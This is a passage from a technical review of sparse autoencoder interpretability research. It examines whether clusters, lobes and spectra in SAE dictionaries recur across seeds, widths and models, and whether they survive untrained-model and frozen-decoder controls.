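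Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of latents allowed to fire exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, 8 active latents were enough. The other types of SAE could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and fewer for the lower-dimensional ones.

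These results concern firing regions rather than decoder directions, but they matter for lobes because researchers derive lobes from firing. In SAEs with 200 latents trained on DINOv2, Hindupur and colleagues found that latents for different classes of image often fired together under ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. Under SpaDE, this happened only for certain pairs. Changing the encoder could therefore change the lobes found in the same model. Neither Hindupur and colleagues nor Costa and colleagues compared lobes across architectures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

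### Firing on the same token and in the same document

Splitting and absorption suggest that co-firing within a token and co-firing within a document may relate to geometry in opposite ways. This is an inference from the loss, and no study has tested it directly.

Latents with similar directions compete to reconstruct the same part of a token's activation. In Dorrell's optimal solution, an active latent reduces the input to any other latent in proportion to the cosine between them. Closely aligned latents should therefore seldom fire on the same token. They can still fire in the same document, since an article about dogs can activate a labrador latent on one token and a poodle latent on another.

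The dog example combines both effects. Absorption stops the latents for "dog" and "labrador" from firing on the same token, so that they fire on different tokens of the same article. It also raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.71.

This could help explain why lobes based on blocks of 256 tokens matched the geometry of Gemma-2-2b's dictionary, while the modules in Kendiukhov's gene model, based on firing at the same position, barely matched the geometry of theirs. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. In Fel and colleagues' vision dictionary, latents that were active together were slightly closer than others, so competition does not always push such latents apart.

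One reason may be that a standard encoder computes each latent's activation separately, so competition between latents is weak. Costa and colleagues found that latents active on the same input overlapped more in standard SAEs than in matching pursuit SAEs. A direct test would calculate phi for the same pairs of latents in a single dictionary, once by token and once by document, and compare both with the cosines.

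### Many latents along one curved feature

A curved feature can also produce a cluster without any hierarchy. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. As they added latents, the loss kept falling slightly, because each latent could cover a shorter arc and fire less often. When latents are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0 with 4 latents, 0.71 with 8 and 0.97 with 24. A dictionary could therefore contain a dense ring of 24 latents to represent one two-dimensional feature of the model.

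Some shapes can absorb far more latents. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature has such a shape and all the others are simple directions. With 100 million latents, the SAE learned only 3 million features, because almost all the remaining latents went to the most common one.

The effect depends on activations having a fixed length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, as it might if a feature occurs with different intensities, extra latents stopped helping beyond about twice the number of dimensions. For a circle, this means four latents, probably one in each direction along two axes, and none are close neighbours. They consider varying intensity the more realistic case.

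Measurements on language models do not suggest that dense tiling is common. In several published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, nearest-neighbour cosines were well above those of random directions, but few were extreme. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest-neighbour cosine was above 0.97. When Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE, all the neighbours were dead, so the pairs were not tiling a curve.

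Bhalla and colleagues found a less orderly arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. Across five types of SAE, the latents for a curved feature overlapped, and reconstructing the feature took many more latents than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired every ten years, depending on the last digit, while others fired depending on the decade. Latents that share a feature in this way need not point in similar directions, so tiling may explain some clusters but probably not most neighbourhoods in a language model's dictionary.

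### The reply that distortion requires something to distort

The latents for labradors and poodles are close because the model's activations for both breeds share the direction g. If those activations had no shared component, splitting would produce latents at right angles. The loss determines whether a shared component gets its own latent or is spread over ten latents, but it cannot create the component. By the same reasoning, a region of code latents implies that activations on code have something in common, even if the SAE exaggerates how closely the individual features are related.

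Dorrell's mathematics supports this reply when the activations are weighted sums of fixed source directions and each latent follows exactly one source. As λ approaches zero, the decoder directions approach the source directions, so the cosines in the dictionary approach those in the model. At larger λ, correlated sources mix slightly. The guarantee does not cover strict hierarchies, because their latents do not remain tied to single sources.

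Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. The reconstructed activations do preserve it, but this does not determine the angles between decoder directions. Reconstruction of the labrador tokens is perfect whether the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions is 0 or 0.71.

Real SAEs may also split hierarchies less thoroughly than the theory of optimal dictionaries implies. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports evidence from SAEs trained on embedding models that features can be recovered at each level of a hierarchy. This need not contradict Dorrell, since a hierarchy is not strict if a specific latent occasionally fires without the general one. The evidence does suggest that a dictionary can keep some general features as well as their more specific combinations.

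The reply shows that the activations contain shared components, but not that the model learned them. Code and prose use different tokens, so even a network with random weights would have different average activations on the two.

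## Whether the structure recurs across seeds, widths and models

If the arrangement of a dictionary is a property of the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should have the same arrangement, even if few individual latents recur. Researchers have often compared single latents across SAEs, and a few times the subspaces that groups of latents span, but there is very little evidence about the large-scale patterns.

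### Latents that two runs share

The seed of a training run determines its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 latents, and both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

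The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

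By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, along a curve that levels off above zero.

The matches are much too close to be due to chance. In 768 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. Even latents whose partners differed between the two pairings had an average cosine of 0.33 with those partners. This may be because the second dictionary covers the same region with different directions, or because both dictionaries favour the same dimensions.

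The training recipe strongly affects the overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they made the SAEs wider or let more latents fire per token, and rose with longer training. The overlap was also higher for ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation than for TopK SAEs.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2b, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, before most individual directions had settled. Peter and Søgaard measured their spectra on SAEs trained with 50 million tokens, so many of the directions in those SAEs had probably not settled. The spectra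 still fell off faster than random ones, a hint that the overall shape forms before the individual latents do.

### Reappearance over 96 runs

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, researchers at T-Tech trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 fired per token. All of them processed the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers chose one SAE as an anchor. For each of its latents, they found the most similar decoder direction in each of the other 95 SAEs and counted a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. The reappearance probability of latent i is

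p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs that contain a match for latent i) / 95

It averaged about 0.75. Most latents returned in nearly every run or in almost none. The researchers called a latent stable if its probability was at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more SAEs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). Their matching rule lets several latents match the same partner, but one-to-one pairing gave almost the same set of matched latents.

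Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, and removing them did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Substrings of words came up in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The sparsity rule changed the proportions considerably. The table compares SAEs of the same width on the same GPT-2 layer.

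| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own firing threshold. In this comparison, the autoencoder types that reconstructed activations better had fewer stable latents.

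The proportions also depend on the model. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the layer where Li and colleagues found lobes, only 1.3% of latents were unstable and 56% were stable. In SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 7 of Pythia 160M, 47% were unstable. If the dictionary in which Li and colleagues found the lobes behaves like these TopK SAEs, few of its directions are specific to its random seed.

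A cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, however, and it does not guarantee that the angles between latents also return. Suppose two latents a and b each reappear with a cosine of 0.7, so that

a′ = 0.7a + 0.71u and b′ = 0.7b + 0.71v

where u and v are unrelated directions of length one. The cosine between a′ and b′ is then only 0.7² = 0.49 times the cosine between a and b. Two neighbours with a cosine of 0.5 in the first dictionary would have one of about 0.25 in the second. Every latent in a neighbourhood could count as stable while the neighbourhood became much looser.

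### A subspace that returns without its latents

The T-Tech researchers next looked at where the unstable latents lie. They measured how many dimensions each group uses by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all.

Four equal nonzero singular values give an effective rank of 4, and two equal nonzero values and two zeros give 2. Values of 3, 1, 0 and 0 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which give an effective rank of 1.75. The participation ratio of the same group is lower, at 1.22 (assuming its average direction is zero), because it squares the singular values, which gives the largest more weight.

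The researchers compared samples of equal size because a small group of directions cannot fill many dimensions. Unstable latents had an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, while stable latents had 0.80 to 0.81, or about 620. A set of 768 random directions would have an effective rank of about 0.81 of the dimension, so stable latents may be spread almost evenly, depending on the sample size. Unstable latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions.

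To see whether these are the same dimensions in every run, the researchers took the r main axes of the unstable latents in SAE a and calculated

‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

where Xₛ contains the unstable directions of another SAE s and Pₐ projects onto the axes from a. This is the share of the second group's squared length that the first group's axes capture. It was nearly as large as the share captured by the second group's own axes, which is the most that any r axes can capture.

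They also trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It reached an F1 score of about 0.7 and did almost as well on directions from other SAEs. If a tenth of latents are unstable, calling every latent unstable would score only about 0.18. So unstable latents occupy a recognisable part of the space in every run, even though the individual latents differ.

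A synthetic experiment shows one way this can happen. The researchers generated 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of 8 of 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspace that the SAEs learned for them was more similar between runs than expected by chance. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to give all the others, so an SAE has many nearly equivalent ways to cover the plane, and the seed determines which one it learns.

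The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable latent. The artificial plane has 2 of 32 dimensions, while the unstable latents of GPT-2 spread over more than half of the space. A simpler explanation for the recurring subspace is that the uneven variance of the activations could draw less important latents towards the same axes in every run. A covariance-matched baseline would test this, but the researchers did not include one.

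### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

Changing an SAE's width tests whether a pattern depends on the number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They used a method called stitching, in which they inserted latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

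Inserting a latent from a wider SAE into a narrow one lowers the error if the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacks, and raises it if the narrow SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction then contains it twice. The latent's maximum cosine with any direction in the narrow dictionary predicted the outcome fairly well. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues called a latent novel if this cosine was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They linked reconstruction latents to their close counterparts in the narrow SAE and swapped each linked group as a whole. By adding novel latents and then swapping these groups, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

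Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel relative to the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. A wider dictionary therefore does more than divide up the regions of a narrower one.

Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a wide dictionary from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. For example, it rebuilt the direction for Einstein from meta-latents including those for scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the meta-latents behind a direction, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

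The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction, though training would raise this somewhat. The wide dictionary is therefore built largely from shared components. The meta-latents also resembled those of a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on the activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

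This is good evidence that components recur across widths. It does not show that the model causes the wide dictionary's latents to be close together, since splitting would also produce latents made of components that a narrow SAE represents separately.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) found more stability in two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every wider SAE, up to a width of 131,072. In some hierarchies, general latents disappeared as the width grew and came back at still greater widths. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Peng and colleagues argue that, at a suitable level of sparsity, wider SAEs recover a growing list of the most common features.

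Peng and colleagues looked for a narrow dictionary's latents in wider dictionaries, while Leask and colleagues looked for a wider dictionary's latents in a narrower one. Their results can both be right, because 70% of 4,096 latents correspond to only about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Even if almost all of the narrow dictionary's latents reappeared in the wide one, we could still know little about how the rest of the wide dictionary is arranged.

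### Comparing different language models

Dictionaries from two models lie in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between directions from the two has no meaning. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead paired latents from the two models' SAEs and compared how the paired latents are arranged in each space.

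They used two measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distances between all latents in one dictionary and between their partners in the other, then takes the rank correlation of the two sets of distances. The correlation is 1 if the distances have the same order in both dictionaries. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each dictionary to its main axes, then finds weighted sums of the axes in one that correlate with weighted sums in the other. The score is the average correlation. Because these sums can stretch a space as well as rotate it, a high SVCCA score does not mean that angles are the same in both models.

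Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9b, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same latents were paired at random. RSA was 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairing. Most latents in a dictionary are nearly the same distance apart, so the order of those distances is mostly noise. A low RSA therefore does not show whether close neighbours in one dictionary are also close in the other. Middle layers generally matched best.

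Groups of latents with a common theme also matched. Between two small Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 emotion latents and 0.65 for 126 calendar latents. The values were 0.15 and 0.07 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each group. Between two Gemma models, country latents scored 0.39 against 0.17 when shuffled, but the difference was not statistically significant. These comparisons are the most direct evidence that a neighbourhood's internal arrangement can recur in another model.

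These scores are limited evidence about whole dictionaries because of how the latents were paired. Lan and colleagues ran both models on the same text and paired each latent with the one whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs without a common word among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

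The surviving latents fire on the same recognisable words in both models and may be arranged more similarly than the rest. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, removing latents for full stops and padding raised the SVCCA between two SAEs from 0.73 to 0.94. Shuffling the pairs does not correct for this selection, because the shuffled pairs contain the same latents. The text was also short, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in such a sample, too rarely for a reliable correlation.

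Comparisons within one model show how much the score depends on the SAEs. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia 70M, using only 100 million tokens. Their average SVCCA at matching layers was 0.38, far below the score for the two different Gemma models. A low score between models can therefore come from poorly trained SAEs. A high score reflects the latents that could be paired more than it reflects the whole dictionaries.

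### What remains uncompared

None of the three large-scale patterns has been fully tested across seeds. There are hardly any parallelograms to compare, because the search in Gemma-2-2b's dictionaries found mostly noise. Researchers could train several meta-SAEs and check whether the same components connect the latents for capitals and countries each time, but no one has done so.

Li and colleagues found the lobes in a single dictionary, varying the affinity measure and the number of clusters but not the seed. Their comparisons between layers also use the same seed throughout if the dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for these models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

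Lobes of code latents would almost certainly recur in any SAE trained on text that includes code, so the important question is whether they recur in the same part of the space. Researchers could test this by training the lobe classifier on one SAE and applying it to another, as the T-Tech researchers did with their classifier for unstable latents.

Lobes also depend on which latents fire, and this can be less reproducible than the latents' directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on Pythia 160M, each with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token. After one-to-one matching, the average decoder cosine was 0.81. But of the latents active on a token in either SAE, only about 40% were active in both, or roughly 23 of each SAE's 40. Firing over whole blocks of text may be more consistent, since a latent that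 misses one token can fire on another in the same block.

The spectrum is the closest to having been properly tested for recurrence. The effective rank of the stable and unstable groups varied by less than 0.01 of the dimension across the 96 GPT-2 runs. Effective rank summarises singular values, so this suggests that the shape of those groups hardly depends on the seed. This result does not cover the slope of the top 100 eigenvalues or the difference between middle and outer layers that Li and colleagues reported.

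### A bias that every run shares

Comparing seeds can reveal patterns that are at least partly accidents of training, but it can't show whether a recurring pattern comes from the model or from the SAE training recipe. All 96 SAEs in the T-Tech experiment had the same loss, width and sparsity rule. If that recipe turns perpendicular features for "dog" and "labrador" into latents with a cosine of 0.71, it can do so in every run. Averaging over more seeds would then give a more precise estimate of the distortion without removing it.

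Nelson and colleagues' experiments include a clear example. They measured how much the latents competing to represent one token overlap. For a set S of latents, their measure is

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all i and j in S that differ. They used the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs on each token, twice as many as actually fire. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R averages 79/768, or about 0.103. In SAEs that allow negative activations, it was 0.183, so the typical cosine was about 0.048 instead of 0.036.

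Adding a penalty on R to the loss lowered R to 0.114, which removed most of the excess over random directions. The reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.177 to 0.179, and neither did the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds, which went from 0.87 to 0.86. Both recipes gave similarly reproducible dictionaries, but with clearly different overlap. Someone who retrained only the original SAE would have found the extra overlap every time and could easily have attributed it to the model.

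Comparing different recipes is therefore more informative than adding seeds. Bhalla and colleagues compared several SAE types using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the least total mismatch. Decoder directions aligned only weakly between types, especially between the distance-based SpaDE and the others. Latent activations aligned strongly when the inputs came from one curved feature, such as the colours. The model's structure can thus appear consistently in latent activations even though decoder directions depend on the type of SAE.

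Even if a pattern recurred across all seeds, widths and architectures, the model might not have learned it, since an untrained network would also respond differently to code and prose.

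## Whether the structure disappears when nothing has been learned

If an SAE dictionary trained on a language model with random weights shows a pattern, the pattern must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. This untrained-model control removes only the language model's learning. The frozen-decoder control instead keeps the trained language model and fixes the SAE's decoder directions at random values, so the dictionary has no learned geometry. Researchers have used both controls mainly to check the scores they use to judge SAEs. The one geometric comparison of trained and untrained models found a small but consistent difference, in a quantity that is barely sensitive to lobes or the spectrum.

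### Readable latents from random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions:

- the model's own starting weights, saved before its training began
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
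- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) left in place

Another experiment replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh random noise at every occurrence, so the same token had a different input vector each time.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents from examples of the text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the latent had fired on highlighted tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version's scores stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

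Many latents in the randomised models were readable because they were simple. A latent that fires only on the token "Monday", for example, is easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing about Mondays. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has zero entropy. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower and did not rise in the randomised models, where most latents continued to respond to one token or a few.

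High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains learned features. They are no evidence about its geometry, because each latent's score depends only on when it fires. Seven day-of-the-week latents would be equally interpretable whether their directions were at right angles or on a circle. Heap and colleagues did not measure the angles between decoder directions.

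### What random layers would do to the geometry

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE works on a random network. One is that random layers preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Each feature keeps its strength but has a new direction. The other reason is that random networks may create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network, the outputs were only slightly sparser for inputs built from sparse features than for Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

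A random square matrix roughly preserves angles, changing most cosines by about 0.02 or less in 2,304 dimensions. If a network has trained embeddings and random layers, the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" can therefore stay close together even though no layer has learned anything. An experiment with such a network could show how much of a dictionary's geometry comes from word vectors alone. If the embeddings are random too, the two vectors start almost at right angles, and latents for single tokens should not form neighbourhoods by meaning.

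The division between code and prose could survive even with random embeddings. At the start of training, attention heads usually spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding tokens, so each adds something like an average of those tokens to the residual stream. Suppose that 20 tokens, such as brackets and semicolons, each make up 2% of code and never occur in prose, and that 20 everyday words do the reverse. If their embeddings are at right angles and have length one, the average contexts of code and prose differ by a vector of length

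√(40 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.126

If the context enters the activation 40% as strongly as the current token, activations on code and prose differ by about 0.05 along this direction. An SAE could build that difference into its latents for code tokens. A single text-type axis needed the same difference to put 88% of latents in the correct lobe. This calculation greatly simplifies a real transformer, but it shows that lobes can match geometry without any learning.

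Shi and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which context survived in an untrained network. The experiment used linear classifiers to read facts about a game from a transformer with random weights. The classifiers scored 0.89 on whether a player still had the right to castle. That right depends partly on how many moves the players have made, which can be read from the transcript without any understanding of the board.

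### Leverage and cross-talk

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compares dictionaries by how much their directions interfere when someone tries to read one latent's activity from an activation vector. A linear reader for latent i is a vector g with g · dᵢ = 1. It also picks up g · dⱼ from every other active latent j, and this interference is called cross-talk. The least possible cross-talk depends on the latent's leverage,

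hᵢ = dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ, where S = Σ dⱼdⱼᵀ

Even the best reader for latent i has a total squared cross-talk of 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is the latent's leverage. If the leverage is 1, the reader picks up no interference, while a low leverage means the latent lies in a crowded part of the space. The leverages of the m latents add up to n, the number of dimensions, so their average is n/m.

The researchers add up the cross-talk for all latents and divide by the lowest total that any dictionary with m directions in n dimensions could have. The result is

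R = n / (m(m − n)) × (Σ 1/hᵢ − m)

This ratio is 1 when all the leverages are equal and higher otherwise. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each has a leverage of 2/3, so the sum of 1/hᵢ is 4.5 and

R = 2/3 × (4.5 − 3) = 1

If two of the directions coincide and the third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. They still add up to 2, but the sum of 1/hᵢ is now 5, so R is 2/3 × (5 − 3), or about 1.33.

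R measures uneven crowding, so it can miss crowding that is the same everywhere. If we add a copy of the third direction, the plane contains two pairs of identical directions. All four leverages are 1/2 and R is 1 again, even though no reader can distinguish the two members of a pair. A dictionary made entirely of equally tight families of split latents would also score close to 1.

The ratio is also insensitive to smooth stretching. Applying the same invertible linear map to every direction changes no leverage at all, and rescaling the directions to length one afterwards usually changes them only a little. For random directions drawn from a stretched Gaussian, the dispersion of the leverages (their standard deviation divided by their mean) is approximately

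√(2/PR − 2/n)

where PR is the participation ratio. In a wide dictionary, R exceeds 1 by about the square of the dispersion. With the participation ratio of 1,220 implied by extending the fitted line for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, smooth stretching would raise R to only about 1.001. A ratio near 1 is therefore compatible with a clearly uneven spectrum.

### Released dictionaries and one untrained model

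The researchers first measured seven sets of random directions, matched in shape to the dictionaries they planned to test. These scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a score near 1 does not require learning, although it had sometimes counted as a sign of efficient learned geometry.

They then measured 24 SAE decoders and 16 output matrices from the feed-forward layers of a language model. All 40 trained matrices scored higher than their random counterparts, with scores from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Even with the best linear reader, these matrices have about 0.5% to 20% more cross-talk than the minimum for their shape.

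Depth affected the ratio more than width did. In dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer. In dictionaries for Pythia 160M, widening the dictionary from 5.3 to 85.3 latents per dimension raised the ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073. The highest ratios in all three groups of Qwen dictionaries came from middle layers, which is also where Li and colleagues found the steepest spectrum in Gemma-2-2b. The other two groups that sampled several layers did not show the same clean pattern.

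A comparison of two dictionary sets published by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether SAE training itself causes the excess. One set comes from SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model with 576 dimensions, and the other from a randomly initialised copy. Both sets were trained with the same SAE recipe and data, on the same ten layers, with 64 latents per dimension.

| Directions | Ratio R | Dispersion of leverage |
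|---|---|---|
| Seven random sets | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| SAEs on untrained SmolLM2-135M | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.060 to 0.078 |
| All 40 trained matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 0.090 to 0.469 |

The dictionaries from the untrained copy scored lower than those from the trained model in all ten layers. The trained model's lowest score was 1.0105, at layer 3. The researchers conclude that the excess reflects what the model learned and that fitting an SAE does not produce it.

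This is good evidence that learning changes the geometry, but some of the excess appears without learning. The untrained model's dictionaries exceed 1 by at least seven times as much as any of the random sets do. Their excesses range from 36% to 62% of the trained model's excess at layer 3, where the trained model is closest to 1. The text, the architecture or the SAE recipe must account for the excess that appears without learning. The comparison also covers only one small model and one random copy of it.

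The result does not show which kind of geometry the model learned, because the difference between the trained and untrained models could come from a steeper spectrum, more uneven crowding or both. Smooth stretching alone would produce the untrained dictionaries' dispersion if their participation ratio were roughly 210 to 280 out of 576, and the trained model's lowest score if the ratio were about 145. Uneven crowding is the more likely cause of the highest score, from Qwen3-8B, because stretching alone would have to reduce 4,096 dimensions to about ten.

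Dead latents, which never fire, could also affect the comparison. They still have decoder directions, which the leverage calculation includes. If these stay near their random starting points, they pull R towards 1. An SAE trained on an untrained model could therefore score lower because more of its latents died or because its directions moved less. The decoder alone is not enough to tell whether either happened. The researchers acknowledge that dead latents can change the score.

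### SAEs with random decoder directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but froze or constrained parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the encoder. In another, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

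| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder, evenly spread directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

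Probing measures how accurately one or five latents predict a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines scored 0.69 on probing, 0.73 on causal editing and 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.72, 0.72 and 0.90 for trained SAEs. These figures make the baselines look stronger than any single one of them is, because the probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The probing score comes from a baseline with a fully frozen decoder, which does much worse on editing, and the editing score comes from one whose decoder could change during training.

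A frozen decoder can reconstruct activations because a large dictionary has so many directions to choose from. If an activation pointed in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the 160 best matches among 73,728 random directions would have an average cosine of only about 0.066 with it, but together they could explain roughly 40% of its squared length. The measured value for evenly spread directions was 43%. A dictionary with no learned arrangement can thus support moderate reconstruction and nearly normal probing scores, so these scores do not show that a dictionary's geometry is meaningful.

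The activation-matched directions come from the same covariance-based method that would give a fairer baseline for the spectrum, so they share only the activations' broad shape. Using them instead of evenly spread directions raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57, a third of the way to the fully trained SAE. The same change closed about 30% of the gap in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b and in Llama-3-8B. Matching the broad shape therefore increases explained variance, but closing most of the gap requires directions that the covariance does not supply. Matching made almost no difference to causal editing.

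A frozen decoder would also be a better null model for lobes than Li and colleagues' random directions, which had no connection to firing. In a working SAE, a latent usually fires when the activation points partly along its direction, even if that direction is random. Suppose the average activations on code and prose differ by 30% of an activation's typical length, and a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with the difference (towards code), a typical amount by chance. If the latent fires on 0.2% of prose tokens, it would fire about two and a half times as often on code. Latents that leaned towards code would then form a lobe, and a classifier could identify them from their directions. Lobes could therefore match the geometry even if neither the model's training nor the SAE's had arranged the directions.

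### Lazy training

During ordinary training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end. At 10% it explained 82%, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. This led Korznikov and colleagues to add the baseline with limited movement. They suggest that SAEs may undergo lazy training, in which many small adjustments reduce the loss without moving the directions far.

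If every direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start, we can write it as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the start and u is the direction of the learned change. When two latents learn the same change from unrelated starts, their final cosine is only 0.6² = 0.36. A large family of latents that shared one learned component could not become much tighter than this. Close neighbourhoods, such as the one around the Golden Gate Bridge latent, probably require more movement.

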